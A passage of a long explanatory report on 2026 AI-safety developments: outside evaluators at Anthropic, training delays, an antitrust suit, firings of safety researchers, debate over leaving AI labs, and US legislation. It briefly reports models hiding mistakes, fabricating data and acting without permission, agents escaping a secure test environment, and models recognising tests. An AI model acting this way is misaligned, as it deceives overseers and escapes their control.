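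Six people from METR, the non-profit evaluator that had earlier tested Anthropic's monitoring systems, followed in October. Anthropic gave them company equipment and desks in its offices. By then it had also signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, which gave it a second reason to let them in.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR fits this description better than Accenture, which formed a business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to help companies adopt Anthropic's model, Claude. Because Accenture earns money from Claude, it has a reason to hope that Claude is safe to sell.

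METR's freedom to publish also has a limit. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) added that Anthropic could require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Both can be true, in which case readers would see METR's conclusions but perhaps not all the evidence for them.

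On November 30, almost twelve weeks after Coxon resigned, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that no specific incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the delay applied to pretraining, the stage Coxon used to work on, and would last until at least January.

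The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated that by waiting, Anthropic would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or roughly ten hours for each week it waits (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The delay is so short because the company's researchers keep working in the meantime.

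Lifland was more impressed by Anthropic's stated plan to experiment with waiting 14 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. He estimated that if Anthropic kept this up as AI took over more of the research, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei suggested that a law start with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland thought would delay full automation of AI research by about two months.

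These figures come from a model with very uncertain inputs, and Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect of the six-week delay. His group also wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, so it was unlikely to be satisfied. But the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more for the delay to give safety researchers even one extra month.

Anthropic's shares rose on news of the six-week delay. The company had gone public on November 19, raising $81 billion in the largest share offering on record. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports the rise alongside mounting criticism of Anthropic from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies. Investors may have thought that the delay would cost little, or that a reputation for caution would help sales. Because the shares rose, the delay does not yet show how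 much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety.

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". It proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. These do not include protection for employees who speak out, though a detailed bill could. Amodei would rely on evaluators to tell the public what happens inside a developer.

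### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They alleged that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, and sought to represent paying subscribers across the country. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the alleged harm was that subscriptions lost value because customers would wait longer for better models.

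The plaintiffs relied mainly on public evidence. Amodei had published his essay on September 12, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all responded favourably the same day. The plaintiffs also cited the July statement as a sign that coordination had begun earlier. Employees had signed that statement to warn the public about competitive pressure. Companies may be less willing to let staff sign similar statements now that this one has been used against them in a lawsuit.

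The subscribers objected to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down. They did not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. Coxon had used the same four words to argue for a slowdown that he hoped the companies might agree on.

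The plaintiffs have to show that an agreement existed. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behavior by competitors is not enough, and four executives who praised the same idea on the same day could each have done so independently. It would also be hard to prove that subscribers had lost anything by September 18, six days after the essay, because no company had announced a delay by then.

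If the plaintiffs did prove an agreement, good intentions might not be a defence. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a professional society that had forbidden engineers to compete on price argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court refused to consider whether competition was harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of it. A developer that defended a slowdown by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

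Amodei had anticipated the problem and, in his essay, asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. That is true of steps a company takes alone, such as inviting evaluators in, but the lawsuit challenges binding limits on the pace of several rivals. Such a limit is the remedy that best fits Coxon's account of a race, but it also exposes companies to the most legal risk.

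### OpenAI's six cases

On September 16, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models during training or evaluation. Hürriyet Daily News reported that the models had tried to hide mistakes, made up data and acted without permission (*OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*). OpenAI promised to disclose such cases more systematically, including any in which models evade oversight or coordinate with one another without approval.

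The announcement came eight days after Coxon's posts, but little besides the timing connects the two. PBS News said it followed repeated warnings, including Coxon's, but that doesn't show the warnings caused it. OpenAI had other reasons to act. METR had published a detailed report on the Hugging Face attack in late August, independent researchers had accused the company of hiding other incidents, and Amodei had just urged every developer to behave as if the attack had happened to it. Drafts of the six reports would help settle the question, because any dated before September 8 would show that the work began before Coxon's posts.

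Whatever prompted them, OpenAI's reports described particular things its models had done, which other researchers could try to reproduce. Coxon had described only how his colleagues talked about danger. But OpenAI chose which six cases to publish, and they may not have been typical.

OpenAI added that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI was conceding part of Coxon's argument, but he thought the pace was already irresponsible, while OpenAI's wording suggests that the limit is still ahead. The wording also gives no way to tell when the company has reached that limit.

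An incident soon tested the pledge of openness. On September 26, Fortune reported a statement from OpenAI that its agents had again escaped a secure test environment the previous weekend and that the company was pausing training for a second time. OpenAI disclosed this embarrassing event fairly promptly.

### Hotlines and published policies

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company also introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues. OpenAI already had a hotline and a "Raising Concerns Policy", which it published in October 2024, five months after the scandal over its exit contracts. The policy lets staff report anonymously, forbids retaliation and confirms that staff may go to government agencies.

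Anthropic took a narrower approach to internal reports that month. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, it promised an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy. A researcher could use this to report that Anthropic had skipped a test it had promised to run, but the policy did not clearly cover a complaint that the test was too easy. Anthropic was more generous about public statements, and promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns.

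Google DeepMind is part of Google, whose general code of conduct provides a helpline and allows staff to report suspected violations of law to a government agency. The code was not written with AI in mind. Like most American whistleblower statutes, it is of little use to someone who wants to go outside the company with concerns about a danger that breaks no law.

California's SB 53 has since narrowed these differences for the safety staff it covers, who can report concerns inside the company or to the state attorney general. But none of the three documents gives staff a clear right to take a concern to an outside evaluator such as METR, which is neither a regulator nor part of the company.

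A hotline also works only if the company responds well to what people report. Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI gave him a formal warning in 2023 or 2024 for sending a security memo to members of its board. If that is accurate, an employee who knew about it would have good reason to distrust any internal channel. Developers could make their channels more credible by publishing how many reports they receive each year, how many lead to a change, and how many of the people who filed reports still work there.

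### A dismissal in January

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had objected to a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raised concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, present the case as part of a pattern. The company said that her departure was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex. She flatly denies the allegation of discrimination.

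OpenAI dismissed her only weeks after she raised her objections, which is suspicious but proves little. A manager can mistreat a colleague and still be right about a product, and a company can use a genuine complaint as an excuse to remove a critic. It would help to know who made the discrimination complaint, whether it came before her objections, and how OpenAI had handled similar complaints against people who had not opposed a launch. OpenAI has those records, which a court could order it to hand over.

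SB 53 had taken effect that same month, but it probably would not have helped her. It protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and the possible harm to children from a chatbot's sexual content, however serious, is not that kind of risk.

### Three researchers and METR

OpenAI's next dispute over a dismissal concerned contact with outsiders. On October 9 the company confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". News of the firings had come out about a week earlier, when Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

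The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak wrote that the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that he had received no further details. OpenAI itself had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI. Developers can currently read much of the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, and Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper warning that changes in training could remove this ability. According to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

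OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company gave no more specific reasons, but said its work depended on a great deal of trust.

The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. Korbak's job could have included talking to METR, and he could still have told METR something he was not allowed to share. An employee can also break an information policy for the sake of safety. How far the accounts conflict depends on what the three disclosed and what the policy said, and OpenAI has published neither.

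METR presumably knows what Korbak told it, so this dispute is easier to resolve than the one in January. If both sides released METR from any confidentiality agreement, METR could say whether the material went beyond what its investigation needed. METR could not settle Balesni's case if his material went to other companies. OpenAI has not said publicly what it accuses each of the three of doing.

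OpenAI gave a similar reason for firing Aschenbrenner in 2024, after he shared a planning document with outside researchers. In both cases the employee and the company disagreed about what was sensitive, and the company's judgement decided the outcome. If OpenAI named someone to approve such material in advance and set a deadline for an answer, it would protect its secrets and leave much less room for suspicion.

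### Is the secrecy justified?

Companies give three main reasons for keeping information confidential. The first is security. Anthropic says some of what it knows about safety would be useful to malicious actors. This is clearly true of a working method for getting a model to help with a biological weapon, or an unpatched flaw in the system that contains the model. But security did not justify OpenAI's old exit contracts, which forbade criticism based on facts that were already public. Nor does it explain why OpenAI did not publicly disclose in 2023 that a hacker had stolen details of its technology, since it could have admitted the breach without describing how to repeat it.

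Companies also have good reason to keep commercial secrets. Anthropic mentions information about computing power and training, which could save a rival months of work. If Coxon is right that developers are in a reckless race, leaking a better training method would speed it up, so even someone who cares only about safety has a reason to protect that method. This argument is weaker for keeping information from METR, an evaluator that does not sell a competing model and that OpenAI had invited in to see things the public could not.

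In October, OpenAI relied on the third reason, trust. People who expect their colleagues to pass documents to outsiders will write less down, and managers may stop inviting safety researchers to meetings where they could be useful. That would be a loss, but the three fired researchers feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about their dismissals had also discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. Which fear is better founded depends partly on whether the remaining employees understand what the three did wrong. They can avoid repeating the breach if it was serious and the rule was clear, but if they know only that someone lost his job over how he talked to METR, their safest course is to tell METR as little as possible.

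Neither SB 53 nor the pending federal bill lists private evaluators among the people to whom employees may safely report concerns. This gap matters at Anthropic, where speaking directly to employees is one of the main advantages of having evaluators on site. Developers could fill it by promising not to punish employees for answering an evaluator's questions truthfully.

None of the three reasons applies to the January firing, because OpenAI did not accuse the executive of revealing anything. Coxon's case shows a different problem with secrecy. He seems to have kept his employers' secrets, and critics dismissed his warning because it contained no evidence. An evaluator who can see the evidence and publish a conclusion can avoid this problem, provided that the company does not control the redactions too tightly. METR could show whether Anthropic controls them too tightly by stating in each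 report how many passages it removed at the company's request, and whether any of them would have changed a reader's view of the risk.

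## What has the testimony changed in the argument among AI researchers?

Jacob Coxon ended his posts by asking researchers at the AI companies whether they should stay quiet or call for different conditions. Most of them already knew the arguments about extinction. Since September 2026 they have argued more openly about whether someone who accepts those arguments should keep working for a frontier developer.

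### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman described this kind of choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its members can leave (exit) or try to change it by complaining (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave, and it can lead them either to protest or to keep quiet.

Managers have more reason to listen to a protest from someone who might resign, if they believe the threat and would miss the person. But actual departures can weaken protest. In Hirschman's example, the parents who care most about education are often the first to move their children from a declining public school to private schools, so the public school loses the people who would have fought hardest to improve it.

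Hirschman also saw a particular difficulty with organisations whose failures harm everyone, including people who have left. An engineer who leaves an AI company, for example, still has to live with whatever it builds. Hirschman thought people in this position could talk themselves into staying longer and longer, because having a decent person inside would seem more important as the organisation got worse.

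### Hubinger agrees and stays

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered Coxon within a day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that he and his colleagues really did believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and were not clearly on track to get one. Stanciuc interprets the reply as Hubinger deciding that the competitive pressure on Anthropic is a good enough reason to keep working there.

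The remark about the plan is better evidence than the percentage. Hubinger can only guess at the chance of extinction, but he is one of the people who would have to write the plan, so he should know whether it exists.

A second Anthropic team leader, Samuel Marks, also backed Coxon while keeping his job. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Marks was writing in a personal capacity. Marks said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that researchers had no reliable way to align their systems, only methods that could "nudge" them towards better behaviour.

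Hubinger's work at Anthropic has included a form of protest. In *evhub's shortform*, he wrote that one of the main duties of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team is to find places where Anthropic might be making a safety mistake. He asked outsiders for suggestions and said they could propose that Anthropic shut down, though he had already heard that suggestion. A team like this can change decisions without the public hearing about it, but managers can also listen politely to an internal critic for years and ignore the advice, and outsiders can't tell how often that happens. Hubinger also wrote on X that there was no plan, which gave the public something to hold the company to.

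### The case for a careful developer in the race

Coxon had said that his colleagues at Anthropic felt they had to get to superintelligence first because they trusted nobody else. 虎嗅网's *多位AI研究人员警告人工智能可能带来灭绝风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, lists this among the reasons researchers give for staying, along with the belief that they can do more good by looking for safeguards from inside. Written out in full, the argument for the company has four premises:

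1. If this company stops, others will build superintelligence anyway.
2. This company is more careful than whichever company would take its place.
3. A careful developer at the front can make the outcome safer, for example by studying the most capable models or setting standards that rivals copy.
4. These benefits outweigh the harm the company does by making the race faster.

The first premise has good support if one company acts alone. More than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement on competitive pressure. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that the world had to coordinate. But the premise could be false if every developer stopped together, which is why the signatories wanted tools for pacing the whole frontier.

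An obvious weakness of the second premise is that staff at every competitor can say the same thing. At most one developer can be the most careful, so staff at any other company who believe theirs is the most careful are mistaken. The people making the judgement also chose to work for the company they are judging. An employee usually sees only one company's safeguards up close, so outside evaluators could help by comparing how several developers handle the same danger.

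The third premise has some support. OpenAI shelved the launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after the model failed the company's own safety tests, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Those tests could stop the launch only because someone inside the company had developed and run them. But one shelved launch doesn't show how many other models should have failed, or whether rivals will be as strict.

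The fourth premise depends on how much an extra competitor makes everyone hurry. In an invented example, a careful developer working at its own pace has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careless one has a 20% chance. If the careful developer drops out, the risk is 20%. If it stays and the two are equally likely to finish first, the risk falls to 15%, so staying looks right. But if the competition makes both of them cut corners, adding 6 percentage points to each one's risk, the average becomes 21%, slightly worse than if the careful developer had dropped out.

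Nobody knows the real numbers. Staff at the careless developer may also believe that theirs is the careful company, and if they do, they will make the same calculation and decide to stay too.

Joe Benton, whom Hubinger managed at Anthropic, described the dilemma for individual researchers in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). Safety researchers feel that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, but that if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Whether to stay may depend on the job. Someone who does pretraining research, as Coxon did, makes models more capable and so directly speeds up the race. A researcher who looks for dangerous behaviour speeds it up less, although good safety work can also make a model easier to sell.

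### Bengio asks them to leave

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, argued the opposite in October. Bengio (2026) addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He conceded that there were real reasons to stay, above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public. But he thought the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of releasing the next model.

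Bengio also said that for years he had played down his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He changed his mind when ChatGPT showed him that the field was much further along than he had assumed. He thinks people at the companies may be making the same mistake by believing whatever lets them keep doing work they love. This is a reason for them to check their arguments, but it doesn't show that any of those arguments is wrong.

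His direct objection to the race argument is stronger. He wrote that the United States, China and the companies were all unprepared to build advanced AI safely. If that is true, a company can be more careful than its rivals and still not be careful enough. In the invented example above, this would be like raising the careful developer's risk from 10% to 19%, which would leave little reason to prefer it.

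Bengio recalled that in 1946 the United States offered to put the atomic bomb under international control, and that the plan collapsed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. He meant this as a warning, but someone at Anthropic could cite the same history to argue that rivals will not stop.

Bengio has an interest in where these researchers go. He founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he wrote that it lacked time and "people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. Critics of the approach doubt that LawZero can catch up, since frontier models are improving quickly and are expensive to match. If they are right, a researcher who moved there might do excellent work that arrived too late, though the companies would still have one fewer person helping them.

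Coxon's testimony visibly influenced Bengio's letter. Bengio quoted Coxon's account in *Time* of "almost resignation" among colleagues who accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible. He asked his readers to reject that attitude.

### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI a few days before Bengio's letter appeared and explained his decision in *The Atlantic*. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he had spent three and a half years at the company, overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches, and led the drafting of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests for severe risks. Robinson was therefore much closer to OpenAI's safety decisions than Coxon had been.

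David Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", a method that becomes more dangerous as models become more capable. *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that he cited OpenAI's failure to prevent its AI from going rogue during testing. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, and blamed how quickly they moved from one launch to the next. He told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that OpenAI's "culture is broken".

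Robinson wanted AI companies to operate like nuclear power plants or airlines, with several layers of safeguards and slow planning, so that one human error could not cause a disaster. This would probably have helped with the Hugging Face attack, in which engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. It is less clear how well it would work against the other problems he raised. Nuclear engineers know what a meltdown is, and reactors don't behave differently during inspections, but Robinson wrote that the AI industry had not even managed to define alignment and that models were getting better at recognising tests.

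OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security on its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. None of this contradicts Robinson, because a company that strengthens its security has usually found it too weak, and the reply did not address his complaint about how fast people work.

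### Who is left when cautious people leave?

The main objection to Bengio's advice is that it would remove the most cautious people from the companies that most need them. Hirschman described the same effect in schools, where the parents who care most about quality are among the first to leave. If every researcher who took the risk of extinction seriously left, those who remained would still have the models, the money and the computing power, and fewer colleagues would object to their decisions.

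OpenAI has already lost many of its safety staff, and its experience gives the objection some support. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that people trying to publish research on the risks of human-level AI faced a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. This is one former employee's account, and it doesn't show that the departures caused the problem, since a company that discourages such research would probably lose researchers for that reason.

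Former employees can still influence the companies. Benton was about to join METR, the evaluator, because he doubted that politicians would restrain AI while outsiders could not see what the companies were doing. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* credits the July statement to groups including one that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, belongs to. Adler thus helped more than a thousand current employees speak together, which they might have found hard to organise from inside competing companies.

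Others leave one developer for another. Jan Leike criticised OpenAI when he resigned in 2024 and signed the July statement as an Anthropic employee. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith explained why he was joining the company from a charitable funder, where he had led a team studying what was at stake in advanced AI. These moves may concentrate cautious people at one company while its rivals become less careful. Whether that makes the world safer depends on which company builds the most dangerous systems first, so the argument about the race applies here too. Under Bengio's advice, people would avoid this problem by leaving all the frontier developers, but they would then lose access to the models.

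### Researchers who reject the premise

Some prominent researchers think the whole dispute rests on a mistake. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence was "complete B.S." He thinks language models are a poor route to human-level intelligence and expects engineers to be able to build safe goals into whatever replaces them.

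The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a different argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world over decades, because businesses and governments adopt new technology slowly, even when it improves quickly in the laboratory. They think people can keep control of AI with familiar methods such as security, monitoring and limits on a system's permissions.

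Progress since then has weakened LeCun's position more than Narayanan and Kapoor's. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI was briefing reporters about a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models, which is hard to reconcile with the view that language models are a poor route to advanced reasoning. But it shows little about how quickly hospitals or banks will change. The Hugging Face attack is a better test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view. It supports them if ordinary security would have prevented it, but counts against them if the companies with the most expertise can't keep such security in place.

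For anyone who considers the extinction risk negligible, Hubinger's decision to stay needs no special defence, and Robinson's complaint is an ordinary one about a careless employer. On this view, an engineer might still leave over fraud, bias or weak security, but not over the risk of extinction.

Surveys show that researchers disagreed widely about the risk before any of these resignations. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. About a quarter put the chance at zero, while almost half put it at 10% or more. The typical answer rose to 10% when the question specified people losing control of AI. Nolan calls the 10% figure close to Hubinger's, but the survey question had no ten-year deadline, so Hubinger is considerably more pessimistic than the typical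 respondent.

The survey covered researchers who had published at major conferences, most of whom did not work for frontier developers, and only about one in six of those invited replied, so it can't confirm Coxon's claim about what people inside the companies believe.

### What people now say on the record

The table sets out some of the main public statements of 2026 and how each relates to Coxon's posts of September 8.

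| Who | When | Position | Connection to Coxon's posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,100 employees of frontier developers | July 28 | The US should support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development | Six weeks earlier |
| Aidan Clark, a research vice president at OpenAI | September 8 | AI may be moving too fast | Hours earlier |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Within a day | Coxon is right, and there is no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | A direct reply |
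| Samuel Marks, Anthropic | Within a day | Developers believe AI could cause extinction, and senior staff worry most | A direct reply |
| Joe Benton, formerly of Anthropic | September 11 | Outsiders must be able to see what the companies are doing | Coxon prompted him to write sooner |
| David Robinson, formerly of OpenAI | Early October | OpenAI is not careful enough | He cited the summer's incidents |
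| Yoshua Bengio | October 8 | Researchers who put safety first should leave | He quoted Coxon |
| Hinton, Bengio and 400 scientists | October 13 | The world needs an international AI regulator, and AI breaches should be public | The letter followed several security incidents |

Clark's post, which Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) describes, shows how easy it would be to overestimate Coxon's influence. Clark wrote that this was the first time the question had come up for him, and if he had posted a day later, Coxon would seem to have persuaded him. The October letter also had other causes. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) links it to the cybersecurity incidents, and Hinton and Bengio had both been giving similar warnings for years.

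The July statement is the best evidence of how widely staff shared these concerns, and it arose independently of Coxon. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported the first count, and the total had passed 1,300 by the morning after Coxon resigned. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it, so for many employees signing carried little risk. The statement was also cautious. It asked for the means to slow down, and someone could sign it without believing that AI might kill everyone or that their employer was behaving badly.

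Coxon most clearly affected what employees would say about their own company under their own names. Hubinger wrote that his employer had no plan for the central problem in his field, which is much harder than signing a statement about competitive pressure. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, had said that he signed in July to help establish "common knowledge", meaning that people act differently once they know that others share their worry and that the others know it too. A junior researcher who feared looking foolish has less reason to keep quiet now that the head of alignment science has publicly put the risk above 10%.

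That account of how testimony spreads inside a company is plausible, but the evidence for it is anecdotal. 虎嗅网 counted seven insiders who issued alarming statements within four days. Journalists found them because they had spoken, and colleagues who thought Coxon was wrong may have said nothing. Benton is the only person in the table who said that Coxon had affected the timing of his statement, and Benton had already left Anthropic by then.

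A few well-known resignations also don't show that staff are leaving faster. Showing that would require monthly figures for how many safety researchers each developer has, how many joined and left, and where those who left went. Marks's claim that senior people worry most would be easier to check. Developers could let an outside group such as METR survey their staff anonymously, ask for a probability with a fixed date, and publish the answers by seniority and team. Repeating the survey every six months would show whether opinion inside the companies was changing or whether people had only become more willing to state it.

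## How have lawmakers and regulators responded?

Within a month of Jacob Coxon's posts, two senators demanded a vote on an AI testing bill, the White House announced voluntary commitments from the leading companies, and the New York City Council publicly questioned four of those companies. Some officials credited whistleblowers, but Coxon's posts may not have caused these responses.

Testimony can cause a policy, speed up one that was already coming, or come before one without affecting it. It can't have caused a bill written before it, though it may have brought the bill publicity. Officials sometimes explain what prompted them to act, but a politician who has just invited whistleblowers to a hearing has a reason to call them important. Another obvious possible cause in 2026 was that AI agents had been breaking into computer systems all summer.

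### Four insiders at the Senate in 2024

Congress had heard much of Coxon's argument two years earlier. On September 17, 2024, four former insiders testified under oath before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut. Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican.

William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, made the most specific allegation. He testified under oath that for long periods, weaknesses in the company's security would have let him and hundreds of other employees steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He also said that OpenAI had repeatedly prioritized fast releases over thorough testing. The oath made these claims more credible, but it added little credibility to his forecast about human-level AI.

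Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, told the senators that the leading companies were entirely serious about building human-level AI. She said some of their staff thought it could be one to three years away, and many thought it might lead to human extinction. The Senate's records therefore already contained Coxon's most famous claim, that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone.

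The other two witnesses spent more time on present harms. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired in 2021, wanted developers to work out in advance how people might use or misuse a system, and to test how well it worked for different groups. David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta, called voluntary self-regulation a myth.

Blumenthal and Hawley asked how far Congress could trust the companies to police themselves and what would help more employees come forward. Both senators already supported regulating the industry, and in September 2023 they had published a framework that would have required developers of advanced models to get a licence from an independent body.

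Twelve days after the hearing, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. In Congress, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill on September 29, 2025, more than a year after the hearing. Saunders and Toner may have influenced its details, but the 2023 framework shows that the senators already wanted something similar before the hearing.

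The witnesses more plausibly helped with whistleblower protection, which Toner and Saunders both requested. Hawley was among the first senators to back the whistleblower bill that Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. But Grassley had written to OpenAI about its contracts the month before the hearing, so the testimony probably added support to an effort already under way because of the contracts.

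### What already existed on September 8

Many of the measures that people discussed after Coxon resigned were older than his posts.

| Measure | When it appeared | Position |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Signed in September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill | September 2025 | No Senate vote by October 1, 2026 |
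| A Senate safety bill from John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz | Under negotiation before the posts | Talks had stalled by September 29, 2026 |
| Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's ban on superintelligence | The week before the posts | No vote by October 1, 2026 |
| New York City's AI bills | September 25, 2026 | Council hearing on October 5 |
| White House accord | September 29, 2026 | Signed, with deadlines in December and January |
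| Hawley's bill on liability for AI agents | Announced on September 29, 2026 | Not yet introduced on October 1 |

Both state laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Coxon didn't cause either law, but insiders who spoke in 2024 may have helped bring about California's. Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo had publicly supported SB 1047, which contained whistleblower protections, and SB 53, the sponsor's later bill, kept such protections.

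The federal government, by contrast, was opposing state regulation of AI. *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Trump set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. The task force sued Colorado first, and the state stripped down its law five weeks later.

### Hawley and Blumenthal ask for a vote

The testing bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require the Department of Energy to set up a programme to test advanced AI. Developers would have to take part and could not release a covered system until they had complied. Those who broke this rule would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to propose permanent rules to Congress, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

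The department would estimate the risk of "adverse AI incidents". According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), these include loss of control and a foreign adversary turning a system into a weapon, but also serious damage to civil liberties, competition or the labour market. Testers can try to find out whether a model will evade its operators, but it is much less clear how they could test its effect on competition, because that depends on who sells the model and to whom.

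In mid-September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote. They explained that incidents of rogue agents hacking public systems had "removed lingering doubts" about what such agents could do (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In the passages Solender quotes, the senators did not cite Coxon.

Solender nevertheless credits the insiders' "doomsday warnings" with reviving several older proposals, including a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran to require a "kill switch" that lets people shut a system down. The timing is consistent with this, since the letter became public a week after Coxon's posts, whereas the attack on Hugging Face had been public since July. But lawmakers had also just watched the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI ask for a slowdown. At most, the evidence supports the view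 that Coxon and his colleagues helped hasten the senators' request for a vote. The senators had not obtained that vote by October 1.

Hawley's case for the bill was also modest. He told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally, and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it" (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

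### Did Coxon bring three senators together?

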